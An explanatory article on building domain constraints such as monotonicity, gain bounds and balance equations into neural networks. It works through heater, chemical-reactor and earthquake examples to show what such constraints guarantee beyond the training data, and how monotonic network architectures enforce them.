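# Building domain constraints into neural networks, and whether they make models more reliable outside the training data

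## What it means to build a constraint into a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A domain constraint is a statement about those outputs that an engineer can make before seeing any examples, such as that more heating cannot cool a room or that a traffic light cannot show red and green at once. Engineers build a constraint into a network by designing the network, its training or the handling of its output so that the statement always holds, or at least holds more often than training on the examples alone would ensure.

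*Informed Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, traces the practice of building constraints into neural networks to the 1990s, when researchers turned logical rules into the neurons and connections of small networks and then refined the weights on data. The survey gives two main reasons for using constraints. There may be too few examples to learn from, and a model that follows only the data may break a law of nature or a safety regulation. In both cases, researchers hope the constraint will keep the model sensible in conditions the examples never covered.

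### Fitting a network, and what its test score covers

Take a network that forecasts the temperature of a room one hour ahead. Its inputs are the room's present temperature, the outdoor temperature and the power of the heater. The engineer has a log that runs from December to February. Each logged hour supplies an input $x_i$ and the temperature $y_i$ that the thermometer showed an hour later. A loss function $L$ scores the gap between the forecast $h(x_i)$ and the reading, often as the squared difference, and training searches for weights that make the average loss over all $m$ examples small:

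$$\text{average loss} = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The standard name for this average is the empirical risk (Varshney and Alemzadeh, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, 2016). It is used in place of the average loss over the whole population of hours that the logged ones came from, which nobody can compute from a finite log.

To check the result, the engineer holds back a random sample of the logged hours and measures the loss on those. A low test error is good evidence that the network did more than memorise its examples. But the held-back hours are winter hours too, and come from the same training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations from which the training examples came. Here, that means one building's winter hours, with conditions in the proportions that occurred that winter. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for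 Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good score of this kind as a contract about average performance on future data from that same distribution, which does not include July.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs beyond the range that the training data cover. A mild January next year would be a shift without much extrapolation, because the log contains some mild hours and the network's errors on them would count for more. July would involve both, because the log contains no outdoor temperature as high as 30 °C and no hot day with the heater at full power.

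The network will still output a number for that hot day. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where there are no training examples, the fitted function depends entirely on its inductive bias, the tendencies that come from the type of function and the training procedure. In the winter log, high power and cold rooms go together because the thermostat ran the heater hardest on the coldest nights. Depending on its weights, the network might predict that the heater warms the room, or it might treat high power partly as a sign of a cold house and forecast a lower temperature when the power goes up. Both sets of weights could fit the winter data about equally well, so the inductive bias could lead training to the wrong one.

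D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good test scores. They found the problem in networks for images, medical scans, language and health records. Changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights, left the ordinary test score about the same but altered the results on tests under unfamiliar conditions. They ask for ways to constrain training towards the behaviour each application needs.

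Data from real buildings have the same gap as in the imaginary heater example. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) observe that even several years of records contain almost no heating in summer, because people heat in winter and cool in summer. They compared their constrained network with an ordinary recurrent network, which processes measurements in time order. The ordinary network fitted the training data more closely, but it forecast warmer rooms with the cooling on than with the heating on. A controller that chose its actions from those forecasts would run the cooling to warm the room.

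Models can fail outside their training data but don't always, and weather forecasting has examples of both. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers withheld the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training, and the model then could not forecast Category 5 storms. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes, using weather in 2022 that broke local records going back to 1979. For heat and cold, the AI systems beat a leading physics-based system at almost every lead time and record margin. For wind, their advantage faded as the records became more extreme. A record in one place may be ordinary weather in another, so the training data may have included comparable heat from elsewhere. Van Velthoven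 and colleagues write that skilful extrapolation requires explicit assumptions about how relationships continue past the data.

A better test score also does not guarantee better performance outside the training distribution. In an image-recognition experiment, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that accuracy inside and outside that distribution rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a good score on one unfamiliar data set can be accidental, and concludes that underspecified tasks call for further information. A domain constraint provides such information.

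### Four places where knowledge can enter

Suppose the engineer wants the forecast never to fall when the heating goes up. One option is to build this rule into the architecture, the layout of the network, which determines what functions it can produce with any choice of weights. Some architectures are monotonic in the heating power, meaning that whatever the weights, the forecast never decreases when that input rises and the others stay fixed. Designers of image networks have long used architecture in a similar way. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole picture, because moving a cat to the left does not change what it is.

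The engineer can also build the rule into the training loss by adding a penalty that grows whenever a forecast breaks it. This penalty needs inputs but no measured answers, as von Rueden and colleagues note, so the engineer can compute it for July hours that nobody has logged.

A third option is to enforce the constraint at the output layer. The rest of the network is unconstrained, and a final step corrects any forbidden answer, for example by moving it to the nearest permitted one. This works well for rules about a single answer, such as the one about red and green lights. It works less well for the heater rule, which compares two forecasts, because the final step normally handles one at a time.

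Finally, an engineer can check the network after training without changing its weights. The engineer can try many inputs or use verification, which checks mathematically whether the trained model satisfies a property for every input in a stated region. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, distinguishes constraints, which prevent violations, from verification, which audits for them. Kumar's models are collections of decision trees, not neural networks, but the same distinction applies. When a model fails verification, the audit produces an input that breaks the rule, so the engineer can see what to fix.

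Von Rueden and colleagues also include the training data among the places where domain knowledge can be added. The engineer could simulate summer hours and add them to the log. This widens the training distribution and may help a good deal, but the network can still violate the rule.

### What soft and hard constraints promise

A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages violations at the inputs where the engineer computes it. The trained model may still violate the constraint, at those inputs or at others. A hard constraint is built into the model's structure, so the model cannot violate it on any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

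The difference matters a great deal for July. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CAffNet* that penalties can work well in practice, but say they are weaker when training data is scarce or when the model meets unfamiliar inputs in use. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that penalizing violations during training does not guarantee that the model will satisfy the constraint in use.

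Guarantees for hard constraints also have limits. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that at least one permitted output exists for every input, which fails if the engineer writes rules that contradict each other. Goertzen and colleagues handle curved constraints by repeatedly correcting the output. Under certain mathematical conditions, this brings the output within any chosen tolerance of the rule, but the output can still violate the rule by up to that amount.

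Some methods enforce a constraint only to within a tolerance. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) sets that tolerance during training. The constraint becomes exact as the tolerance approaches zero, while a large tolerance leaves the network effectively unconstrained. This flexibility is useful when instruments are noisy, because their readings will not satisfy even a true physical law exactly.

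A successful verification gives a guarantee as firm as a hard constraint's, but only inside the region it covers. Kumar's proofs apply to roughly the ranges seen in the data, and Kumar describes anything beyond them as extrapolation. For the winter heater, a proof over winter temperatures would not cover July, so the engineer would have to extend the region to summer temperatures and run the check again.

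### Compliance, accuracy and safety

Compliance, accuracy and system safety are separate properties. A model is compliant if it satisfies its constraint and accurate if its predictions match what happens. System safety means that the whole system using the model avoids harm. People easily confuse the three, partly because a model that breaks a law of physics looks like a bad model in every way.

Kumar's results show a difference between the first two. The models were built to predict lateral spreading, in which soil liquefied by shaking slides sideways towards a river bank or other open face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Kumar set four rules, including one that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk and another that forbids a prediction of spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down. An unconstrained model was right for 82.5%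 of the test sites but violated all four rules. A version with monotonic constraints satisfied the rule about shaking but violated the other three, and was right for 69.3%.

On this test, the more accurate model followed the constraint less closely. But the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the 13-point difference in accuracy does not show which model would do better in the next earthquake.

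A model that answers "no spreading" for every site obeys all four of Kumar's rules at every possible input. For example, it never predicts spreading over deep groundwater, and stronger shaking never lowers the risk it predicts, because its answer never changes. But it is wrong about every site that did spread, which is about 42% of them. A city that used this model to plan its pipes and foundations would get no warning anywhere.

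Less extreme cases occur in practice. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), a simple linear model of a building correctly predicted higher temperatures under heating than under cooling in every case, but it underestimated the size of the effect.

A network can also comply better with a constraint without predicting more accurately. Marsh and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a simulated lithium-ion battery, one of them with a voltage law and an energy balance built in. The two predicted about equally well, but the constrained network's typical violation was over a hundred times smaller for the voltage law and over ten thousand times smaller for the energy balance.

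A model that is both compliant and accurate may still be part of an unsafe system. A stuck valve or a faulty thermometer can overheat a room however good the forecasts are. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the specified constraints, and do not ensure that the list of constraints is complete, that the model of the system is accurate, or that conditions in use match those of training. They warn that relying too heavily on the method could lead to unsafe behaviour if the engineer has left out a hazard.

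### Designing a hazard out

This idea fitted within safety engineering before machine learning adopted it. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where risk concerns harms with known probabilities and uncertainty concerns harms with unknown ones. Minimising an average loss addresses the risk but does little about the uncertainty. It also ignores harm unless the loss function includes it. Squared error, for example, penalises a forecast two degrees too high the same as one two degrees too low, even if only one of them leads to frozen pipes.

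Varshney then adopts four strategies from engineering. Inherently safe design removes the hazard itself, as when an airship builder avoids using hydrogen instead of adding equipment to stop it igniting. The other three are safety reserves, such as a beam stronger than its load requires; safe failure, as with an electrical fuse; and procedural safeguards, such as audits and posted warnings.

Varshney's examples of inherently safe design in machine learning are using models that people can interpret and removing inputs that don't causally affect the outcome. A hard constraint also qualifies, since it excludes a class of harmful functions before training begins. Varshney argues, without measurements, that such restrictions may lower accuracy on an ordinary test and still make the model safer, because they reduce uncertainty. D'Amour and colleagues are more hopeful that the right restrictions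 need not lower test accuracy at all. Results from the earthquake and battery models suggest that this depends on the case.

There is good reason to remove a hazard rather than catch it later, because a hard constraint does not rely on anyone noticing that conditions have become unfamiliar. One common safe-fail device lets a classifier decline to answer when a case lies close to its decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another. But Varshney and Alemzadeh note that in regions without training data, the position of that boundary may reflect only inductive bias, so distance from it is a poor measure of confidence. The device is therefore least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when the operator needs it most.

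Inherently safe design removes only the hazards the engineer has identified. For example, an airship without hydrogen can still collide with a mast. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's four strategies to self-driving cars, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and focused on safe failure and safety margins instead.

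## Choosing a constraint and working out what it fixes beyond the data

Before an engineer can build "more heating cannot cool a room" into a network, the sentence has to become a formula. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output and $x_j$ for one of its inputs. The gain is the change in the output per unit change in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. For a smooth function, this is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$. The usual kinds of knowledge look like this:

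| Kind of knowledge | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of an effect | More heating never lowers the temperature | $\partial f/\partial x_j \ge 0$ |
| Bounds on a gain | Each extra kilowatt adds between 0.5 and 3 degrees | $0.5 \le \partial f/\partial x_j \le 3$ |
| Convexity or concavity | Each extra kilowatt adds no more than the one before (concave) | $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j^2 \le 0$ |
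| Balance equation | Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises the amount inside | $m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}} - \Delta m = 0$ |
| Logical exclusion | A traffic light is not red and green at once | $r + g \le 1$, where $r$ and $g$ are each 0 or 1 |
| Set of permitted actions | The controller may ask the heater for at most 7 kW | $0 \le u \le 7$ |

A convex function has a second derivative that is never negative, so each extra unit of input adds at least as much to the output as the one before. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) uses such sign conditions on the first and second derivatives of a fitted curve, and notes that an engineer can impose several at once.

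A rule need not describe the whole system. In *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning* (2026), one of the networks learns a process for which the researchers supply only a mass balance, which partly defines the physics. A single dataset can also have many logical rules, such as the 243 that researchers have written for one set of driving videos.

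### What the formula has to state

The formula $\partial f/\partial x_j \ge 0$ is still incomplete, because it leaves out where the rule holds. For the heater, a full version would be

$$h(s, T, p') \ge h(s, T, p) \quad \text{whenever} \quad 0 \le p \le p' \le 7 \ \text{ and } \ -15 \le T \le 40,$$

where $h$ is the forecast, $s$ is the room's present temperature, $T$ is the outdoor temperature and $p$ and $p'$ are two levels of heater power in kilowatts. This names the input that changes, the inputs that stay fixed and the region where the engineer believes the rule.

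The fixed inputs matter because the rule compares two forecasts for the same hour. The winter log's high-power hours were also its coldest, so comparing them with low-power hours would mix the effect of power with the effect of the weather. The region matters because the rule can fail at a physical limit. A fuse might blow at 8 kW, for example, and then asking for more power would leave the room colder.

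The inequality sign also needs care. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a monotonic network in words as one whose output increases with any increase in the input. Its formula is weaker:

$$t' \ge t \implies \Psi(t') \ge \Psi(t)$$

Here $\Psi$ is the network, and $t$ and $t'$ are two inputs. The second $\ge$ allows equal outputs, so a network that gives the same answer for every input, like the model that never predicted an earthquake's ground spreading, satisfies the formula. A heater model whose output doesn't depend on the heater's power would also satisfy it. The engineer can exclude that model by requiring a minimum gain, such as 0.5 degrees per kilowatt, but then has to know that minimum.

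### Four measurements and a forecast at 7 kW

Suppose the engineer measures how much a heater warms a room and gets rises of 4, 7, 9 and 10 degrees at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kW. The measurements have no noise, and the other conditions stay the same. The engineer now wants to predict the rise at 7 kW, well beyond the data.

If the only constraint is that the temperature rise never decreases as power increases, the predicted rise at 7 kW must be at least the 10 degrees measured at 4 kW. The constraint sets no upper limit, so predictions of 10, 15 and 500 degrees would all satisfy it.

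We now add the gain bounds from the table, 0.5 and 3 degrees per kilowatt, for powers from 1 kW upwards. They cannot hold all the way down to zero, because a heater that is off adds no warmth and the first kilowatt added 4 degrees, which exceeds the upper bound. The 3 extra kilowatts from 4 kW to 7 kW must add at least $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ degrees and at most $3 \times 3 = 9$. Since the measurement at 4 kW was 10 degrees, the answer lies between 11.5 and 19 degrees. The other measurements give looser limits. Starting from 3 kW, for example, the range is $9 + 4 \times 0.5 = 11$ to $9 + 4 \times 3 = 21$.

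Between measurements, the same rules allow a much narrower range. At 2.5 kW, monotonicity limits the rise to between 7 and 9 degrees, the values at 2 and 3 kW. The gain bounds narrow this further. Working up from 2 kW, they limit the rise to between $7 + 0.25 = 7.25$ and $7 + 1.5 = 8.5$ degrees. Working down from 3 kW, they limit it to between $9 - 1.5 = 7.5$ and $9 - 0.25 = 8.75$ degrees. Both must hold, so the rise is between 7.5 and 8.5 degrees.

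A further rule can narrow these limits a great deal. Suppose the engineer also knows that the response is concave. The last measured kilowatt added 1 degree, so no later kilowatt can add more, and the upper limit at 7 kW falls from 19 to $10 + 3 \times 1 = 13$. A concave curve also cannot pass below the straight line between neighbouring measurements, so the lower limit at 2.5 kW rises to 8.

| Rules in force | Rise at 2.5 kW | Rise at 7 kW |
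|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | 7 to 9 | at least 10 |
| Monotonic, gain between 0.5 and 3 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 11.5 to 19 |
| The same, and concave | 8 to 8.5 | 11.5 to 13 |

The gain bounds alone limit the value at 7 kW to between 11.5 and 19 degrees, and every value in that range remains possible. A curve that climbs by a constant $g$ degrees per kilowatt after 4 kW reaches $10 + 3g$ at 7 kW, and $g$ can be anything from 0.5 to 3. All these curves can match the four measurements exactly and obey both rules at every power from 1 kW upwards. Depending on their inductive bias, one trained network might predict 12 degrees and another 18, and both would obey the rules.

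The range also widens with distance from the data, by 2.5 degrees for every kilowatt beyond 4, so at 10 kW it runs from 13 to 28 degrees. If the true value and the forecast both lie between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, the error cannot exceed $U - L$, which is 7.5 degrees at 7 kW. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* gives this cap for curves with known bounds, but calls it a naive worst case that is normally loose.

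### A tighter bound can come with a larger error

A 2026 theorem gives only limited assurance that a true rule will bring a forecast closer to the truth when the rule still leaves a wide range. In *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing*, Yang and Zhang (2026) study how a scanner can stop measuring once it has enough data for a good image. They record how far each new batch of measurements differs from what the image reconstruction predicted, fit a polynomial to the logarithm of these differences, and extend it to later batches. The differences should generally shrink as measuring goes on, so Yang and Zhang replace the fitted polynomial with the nearest one that never rises. This replacement is a projection onto monotone functions, with distance measured over the batches already collected.

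Let $E$ be the squared error of the unconstrained fit over those batches, and $D$ the squared distance by which the projection moves it. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which a polynomial's squared size can grow from the past batches to the future ones. Then

$$\text{future squared error} \le C \cdot E \ \text{ (unconstrained)}, \qquad \text{future squared error} \le C \cdot (E - D) \ \text{ (monotone)}.$$

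The proof assumes that the true trend is monotone and is a polynomial the method can fit. The monotone polynomials form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also monotone. Because this set contains the true trend, moving the fit to the nearest monotone polynomial reduces the squared error by at least $D$, but only on the past batches. Yang and Zhang point out that they are comparing upper bounds on the error, and that the monotone fit does not necessarily have the smaller actual error in every data set.

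A model that obeys a true constraint can still predict less accurately than one that violates it. Suppose a closed tank has no outlet, so its water level cannot fall, and nobody adds water, so the level stays at 10 cm. A faulty gauge reads 12, 11.5 and 11 cm at hours 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to these readings predicts 10 cm at hour 5, which happens to be correct. The best-fitting line that never falls is flat at 11.5 cm, so its prediction is 1.5 cm too high.

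Over the three measured hours, the flat line is closer to the truth, with squared errors that add up to 6.75 instead of 7.25. For straight lines and these hours, $C$ is $29/6$, so the guaranteed maximum error at hour 5 drops from about 5.9 cm to 5.7 cm. But the actual error there rises from 0 to 1.5 cm, because the original line's errors in slope and level happened to cancel at hour 5, and the rule corrected only the slope.

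Correcting the model in the extrapolation region can give a stronger guarantee. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, start with an anchor, a reference function with a proven limit on its distance from the true function in that region. They then replace the model with the nearest function within that distance of the anchor, measuring all distances over the extrapolation region. They prove that this never increases the overall error there, and reduces it whenever the original model was outside the limit.

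The heater's range at 7 kW, 11.5 to 19 degrees, works as a simple anchor with a centre of 15.25 degrees and a limit of 3.75 degrees on either side. If a model forecasts a rise of 25 degrees, moving the forecast to 19 reduces the error by exactly 6 degrees, wherever in the range the true rise lies. But Hay and Sharon warn that a limit set too low may exclude the true function. If the gain bound were wrong and the real rise were 22 degrees, the constraint would change a correct forecast of 22 to an incorrect 19.

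### A rule that is true in the data and false beyond it

A reaction scheme from van de Vusse's 1964 paper *Plug-flow type reactor versus tank reactor* is a textbook case in chemical engineering of a sign rule that fails. A chemical A turns into a wanted product B, which turns into an unwanted product C, while pairs of A molecules also combine into D. In van de Vusse's case, A was cyclopentadiene and B was cyclopentenol, according to *Non-smooth optimization for robust control of infinite-dimensional systems* (2018).

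In the usual benchmark, A flows steadily into a stirred tank and the mixture flows out at the same rate. With the values that Bhatt and Sharma (2021), in *Volterra model-based control for nonlinear systems via Carleman linearization*, give for a reactor at constant temperature, the concentrations in moles per litre follow

$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = q(10 - C_A) - 50C_A - 10C_A^2, \qquad \frac{dC_B}{dt} = 50C_A - 100C_B - qC_B.$$

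Here $q$ is the feed flow in tank volumes per hour. At steady state both rates of change are zero. Solving the first equation for $C_A$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$C_A = \frac{-(50+q) + \sqrt{(50+q)^2 + 400q}}{20}, \qquad C_B = \frac{50\,C_A}{100+q}.$$

| Feed flow $q$ (tank volumes per hour) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 77.5 | 120 | 172.5 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady concentration of B (mol/l) | 0.908 | 1.165 | 1.250 | 1.266 | 1.219 | 1.117 | 1.062 |

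At low flow, B stays in the tank long enough to turn into C, so a faster feed raises the concentration of B by carrying it out sooner. At high flow, much of the A leaves before it reacts, so a faster feed lowers the concentration of B. The gain is positive up to about 1.29 tank volumes per minute, zero at that flow, where the concentration of B peaks, and negative above it. *Steady-State and Dynamic Behavior*, a section of Bequette's textbook *Process Control*, shows that two flows, 0.5714 and 2.8744 tank volumes per minute, both give 1.117 mol/l of B. The gain is positive at the lower flow and negative at the higher one.

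Suppose a plant's log covers feed flows only up to 60 tank volumes per hour. In every record, the concentration of B rises with the flow, so an engineer builds that rule into a network as a hard constraint. The network fits the log perfectly and gives 1.250 mol/l at a flow of 60, so the constraint forces it to predict at least 1.250 at every higher flow. At a flow of 200, the true concentration is 1.062, and the forecast is too high by at least 0.188. The error keeps growing at higher flows, because the true concentration falls towards zero and the constraint prevents the forecast from falling with it.

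An unconstrained network might also be wrong at 200, but it could be right, whereas the constrained one has to be wrong there. New data would not fix this. If the constrained network had to fit only the records at 60 and 172.5, it could not match both without breaking the rule. With squared error as the loss, its best fit would be to predict the average of the two recorded values, about 1.18, at both flows. It would then be wrong at 60 too, where it used to be right.

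Operators also have a reason to run the plant where the rule fails. Gatzke and Doyle, in *Multiple Model Approach for CSTR Control*, note that operators want as much B as possible, and the best operating point is exactly where the gain changes sign. Conditions at that point can also change. In their simulation, which includes heat, a drop in cooling water flow lowered the highest reachable concentration of B below the target. A region defined only by feed flow might therefore become wrong when other conditions change.

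The sign also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. In the equation for B, a higher $q$ immediately increases the loss term $qC_B$, while the extra A takes time to build up and react. At 34.3 tank volumes per hour, raising the feed slightly therefore lowers B at first and raises it later. A rule that is correct at steady state would be wrong for a forecast ten seconds ahead.

Other processes have the same problem. *Relay Feedback Tests for Highly Nonlinear Processes*, by Lin, Huang and Yu, examined the production of methyl acetate by reactive distillation, which combines a reaction and a separation in one unit. The steady-state gain of the product's composition changed sign as the size of the test step varied between −10% and +10%. Some biological responses also rise and then fall as the dose of a substance increases.

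Some rules still hold after the sign changes. In the van de Vusse reactor, every molecule of A that enters leaves as A, B or C, or as half of a D. With a feed of 10 mol/l of A, the balance is $C_A + C_B + C_C + 2C_D = 10$ at any steady flow, on either side of the peak. This balance is therefore safer to impose than the sign rule, but it constrains B less tightly because many mixtures add up to 10.

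### Checks before training

Someone has to judge whether a constraint is correct. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) surveyed five clinicians while building a model of ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. The researchers asked how increasing each feature would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. When a majority expected the effect always to go in the same direction, they discussed the feature with their main clinical collaborator. This produced monotonic rules for 9 of the 23 features, including age and cancer stage. The researchers chose a survey over a literature search because it was quicker and because much clinical experience is not well documented.

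Agreement among experts is good evidence that a rule holds under the conditions they have seen. Operators who had only run the reactor below 60 tank volumes per hour could all sincerely endorse the wrong rule. It is better to ask what mechanism makes the rule true and what would stop that mechanism from working. A chemist who knows that A needs time to react and that B goes on to become C has reason to expect a peak.

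The labelled data can then rule out some mistaken constraints. Without noise, a single pair of measurements can be enough to refute one. If the engineer had capped the heater's gain at 2 degrees per kilowatt, the rise from 4 to 7 degrees between 1 and 2 kW would have refuted the cap. Noisy data need a statistical test, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) offers one from credit scoring, which compares models trained with the intended monotonic rules, with no rules, and with the signs reversed. The reversed rules consistently reduced performance more than the intended ones, often by ten times as much or more. If an intended rule reduces performance about as much as a reversed one, the engineer should reconsider it.

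This test works only where there are labels. On the reactor's log up to 60, the intended rule would not worsen the fit and the reversed rule would worsen it a great deal, so the intended rule would pass easily even though it is false. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) similarly recommends testing language models on both sides of the boundary where a physics formula stops being valid, because a reasonable-looking number can conceal an invalid approximation. For the reactor, even a few measurements above 77.5 would be more useful than many below it.

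The log contains a hint that the reactor's response could turn around. *A necessary condition for non-monotonic dose response* (2024) explains that a response with a smooth derivative can turn around only if that derivative passes through zero. The reactor's average gain falls towards zero, from 0.013 between flows of 20 and 40 to 0.004 between 40 and 60. But the heater's gains also fall, from 3 to 2 to 1, even though a working heater does not start to cool the room. A shrinking gain is therefore a reason to go back to the expert, but is not enough to establish that the response will turn around.

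The engineer also has to know whether the rule holds with the other inputs fixed or only on average. The average version has a name, partial dependence. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, compute it by setting the input of interest to a chosen value in all $N$ records, leaving each record's other inputs as they were, and averaging the outputs:

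$$\text{PD}(x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(x_j,\, x_{\text{rest}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a model predicts that opening a vent warms a room by 3 degrees in summer and cools it by 1 degree in winter. If half the records come from each season, the average effect is a warming of 1 degree, so the partial dependence plot rises steadily even though the prediction falls for every winter record. Vallon and colleagues asked their clinicians about effects with the other features fixed, but looked for violations in partial dependence plots. These plots can reveal a model that breaks a rule on average, but they can miss one that breaks it for some patients if its predictions for others offset the violations.

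Holding the other inputs fixed can also create an impossible case. The prostate model's features include the stage of the original tumour and the overall stage group, which doctors work out partly from the tumour stage. For some patients, one cannot rise while the other stays the same. A rule about that comparison constrains the model at points where no patient's data could confirm or refute it.

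When only the average effect is known, the engineer can constrain the average. Claes and colleagues do this with a penalty in the training loss. In one synthetic test, they removed every training example in which a certain input exceeded 0.75, but applied the penalty at evenly spaced points across the input's full range. The constrained network lost less accuracy beyond 0.75 than an unconstrained one. But they had supplied the correct mathematical form of the average response, including for the missing part of the range. With a penalty on the average, the network could still correctly predict that opening the vent cools the room in winter. A hard rule that opening the vent never cools the room would prevent that prediction.

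## Making a network monotonic by its structure

Once an engineer has decided on a sign rule and the region where it holds, they can enforce it by choosing a network that can represent only functions that obey it. This requires only small changes to an ordinary network.

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $h$, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation function:

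$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ holds the layer's weights and $b$ its biases. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the curve never falls. Take two lists $h$ and $h'$, where no entry of $h$ exceeds the matching entry of $h'$. Then

$$h \le h' \;\Rightarrow\; Wh + b \le Wh' + b \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(Wh + b) \le \sigma(Wh' + b).$$

The first step holds because the weights are non-negative, and the second because the curve never falls. Applying the same argument to each layer in turn shows that raising an input can never lower the output. The proof doesn't use the training data, so it holds in July as well as winter. If the output should fall as an input rises, the engineer reverses the sign of that input before feeding it in.

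Training can make weights negative unless the method prevents it. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) trains unrestricted numbers and uses their squares as the weights. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) resets negative weights to zero, or to random numbers near zero, after each training step. It also points out that a network with some negative weights can still be monotonic, so the sign restriction is sufficient but not necessary.

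Later papers usually trace the restriction to Archer and Wang (1993), in *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints*. The method in their earlier working paper, *The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network Training*, was less strict. In a network with one hidden layer, the gain from input $j$ has the same sign as

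$$\sum_i v_i\, w_{ij}\, s_i,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from the input to hidden neuron $i$, $v_i$ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and $s_i$ is the slope of the neuron's S-shaped activation, which is positive and at most 0.25. Some products $v_i w_{ij}$ may be negative if the positive ones outweigh them. Archer and Wang tested a worst case, giving every negative product the slope 0.25 and every positive product the smallest slope possible for inputs between 0 and 1. If a training step would fail the test, they took a smaller step. This admits some networks that the sign restriction excludes, but the guarantee stops at the edge of the range from 0 to 1.

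### The convexity limit

Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, which is zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU never decreases, so the proof above applies, but it is also convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function. The network is therefore convex, and once it starts to rise it can never level off.

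Consider the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 3). They rise from left to right, so plenty of monotonic functions pass through them. A convex function cannot, because its value at a midpoint is at most the average of the values at the two ends:

$$f(1) \le \frac{f(0) + f(2)}{2} = 1.5$$

Adding neurons does not help. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) fitted such a network to the curve $x^3$, which is concave below zero, and found that going from 2 neurons to 32 made no significant difference there.

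The heater from the previous section has the same problem. It warmed the room by 4, 7, 9 and 10 degrees at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kW, so each kilowatt added less than the last. The best convex fit by squared error is the straight line $2.5 + 2p$, where $p$ is the power in kilowatts. The line misses each measurement by only half a degree, but it predicts a rise of 16.5 degrees at 7 kW, whereas a concave response through the measurements could reach at most 13. The network satisfies the sign rule but extrapolates badly because it can only fit convex functions.

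The older sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, is neither convex nor concave, so it avoids this limit. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded region, using a number of layers that grows with the number of inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman showed in 2022 that with activations that jump from one value to another, four layers are enough for any number of inputs.

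Sigmoids are harder to train, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the slope of the activation, which is close to zero where the curve levels off. Poorly chosen starting weights can put many neurons on these flat parts from the beginning. But the difficulty is manageable on small problems. In Sartor and colleagues' comparison, a plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights classified 89% of test cases correctly on a heart disease data set, the same as Runje and Shankaranarayana's more elaborate design.

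### Planes and look-up tables

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, built a monotonic function out of flat pieces:

$$f(x) = \min_k \, \max_j \left( w^{(k,j)} \cdot x - t^{(k,j)} \right)$$

Each bracket defines a plane, or a straight line if there is only one input. For a given input, the network finds the highest value in each group of planes, numbered by $k$, and outputs the lowest of these maximums. Sill kept the weights positive by writing each as the exponential of an unrestricted number. When an input rises, every plane's value rises, so neither the maximums nor their minimum can fall.

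The maximum produces convex bends and the minimum produces concave ones. For the heater, three groups with one line each are enough:

$$f(p) = \min(1 + 3p,\; 3 + 2p,\; 6 + p)$$

This gives exactly 4, 7, 9 and 10 degrees at the four measured powers, and 13 at 7 kW.

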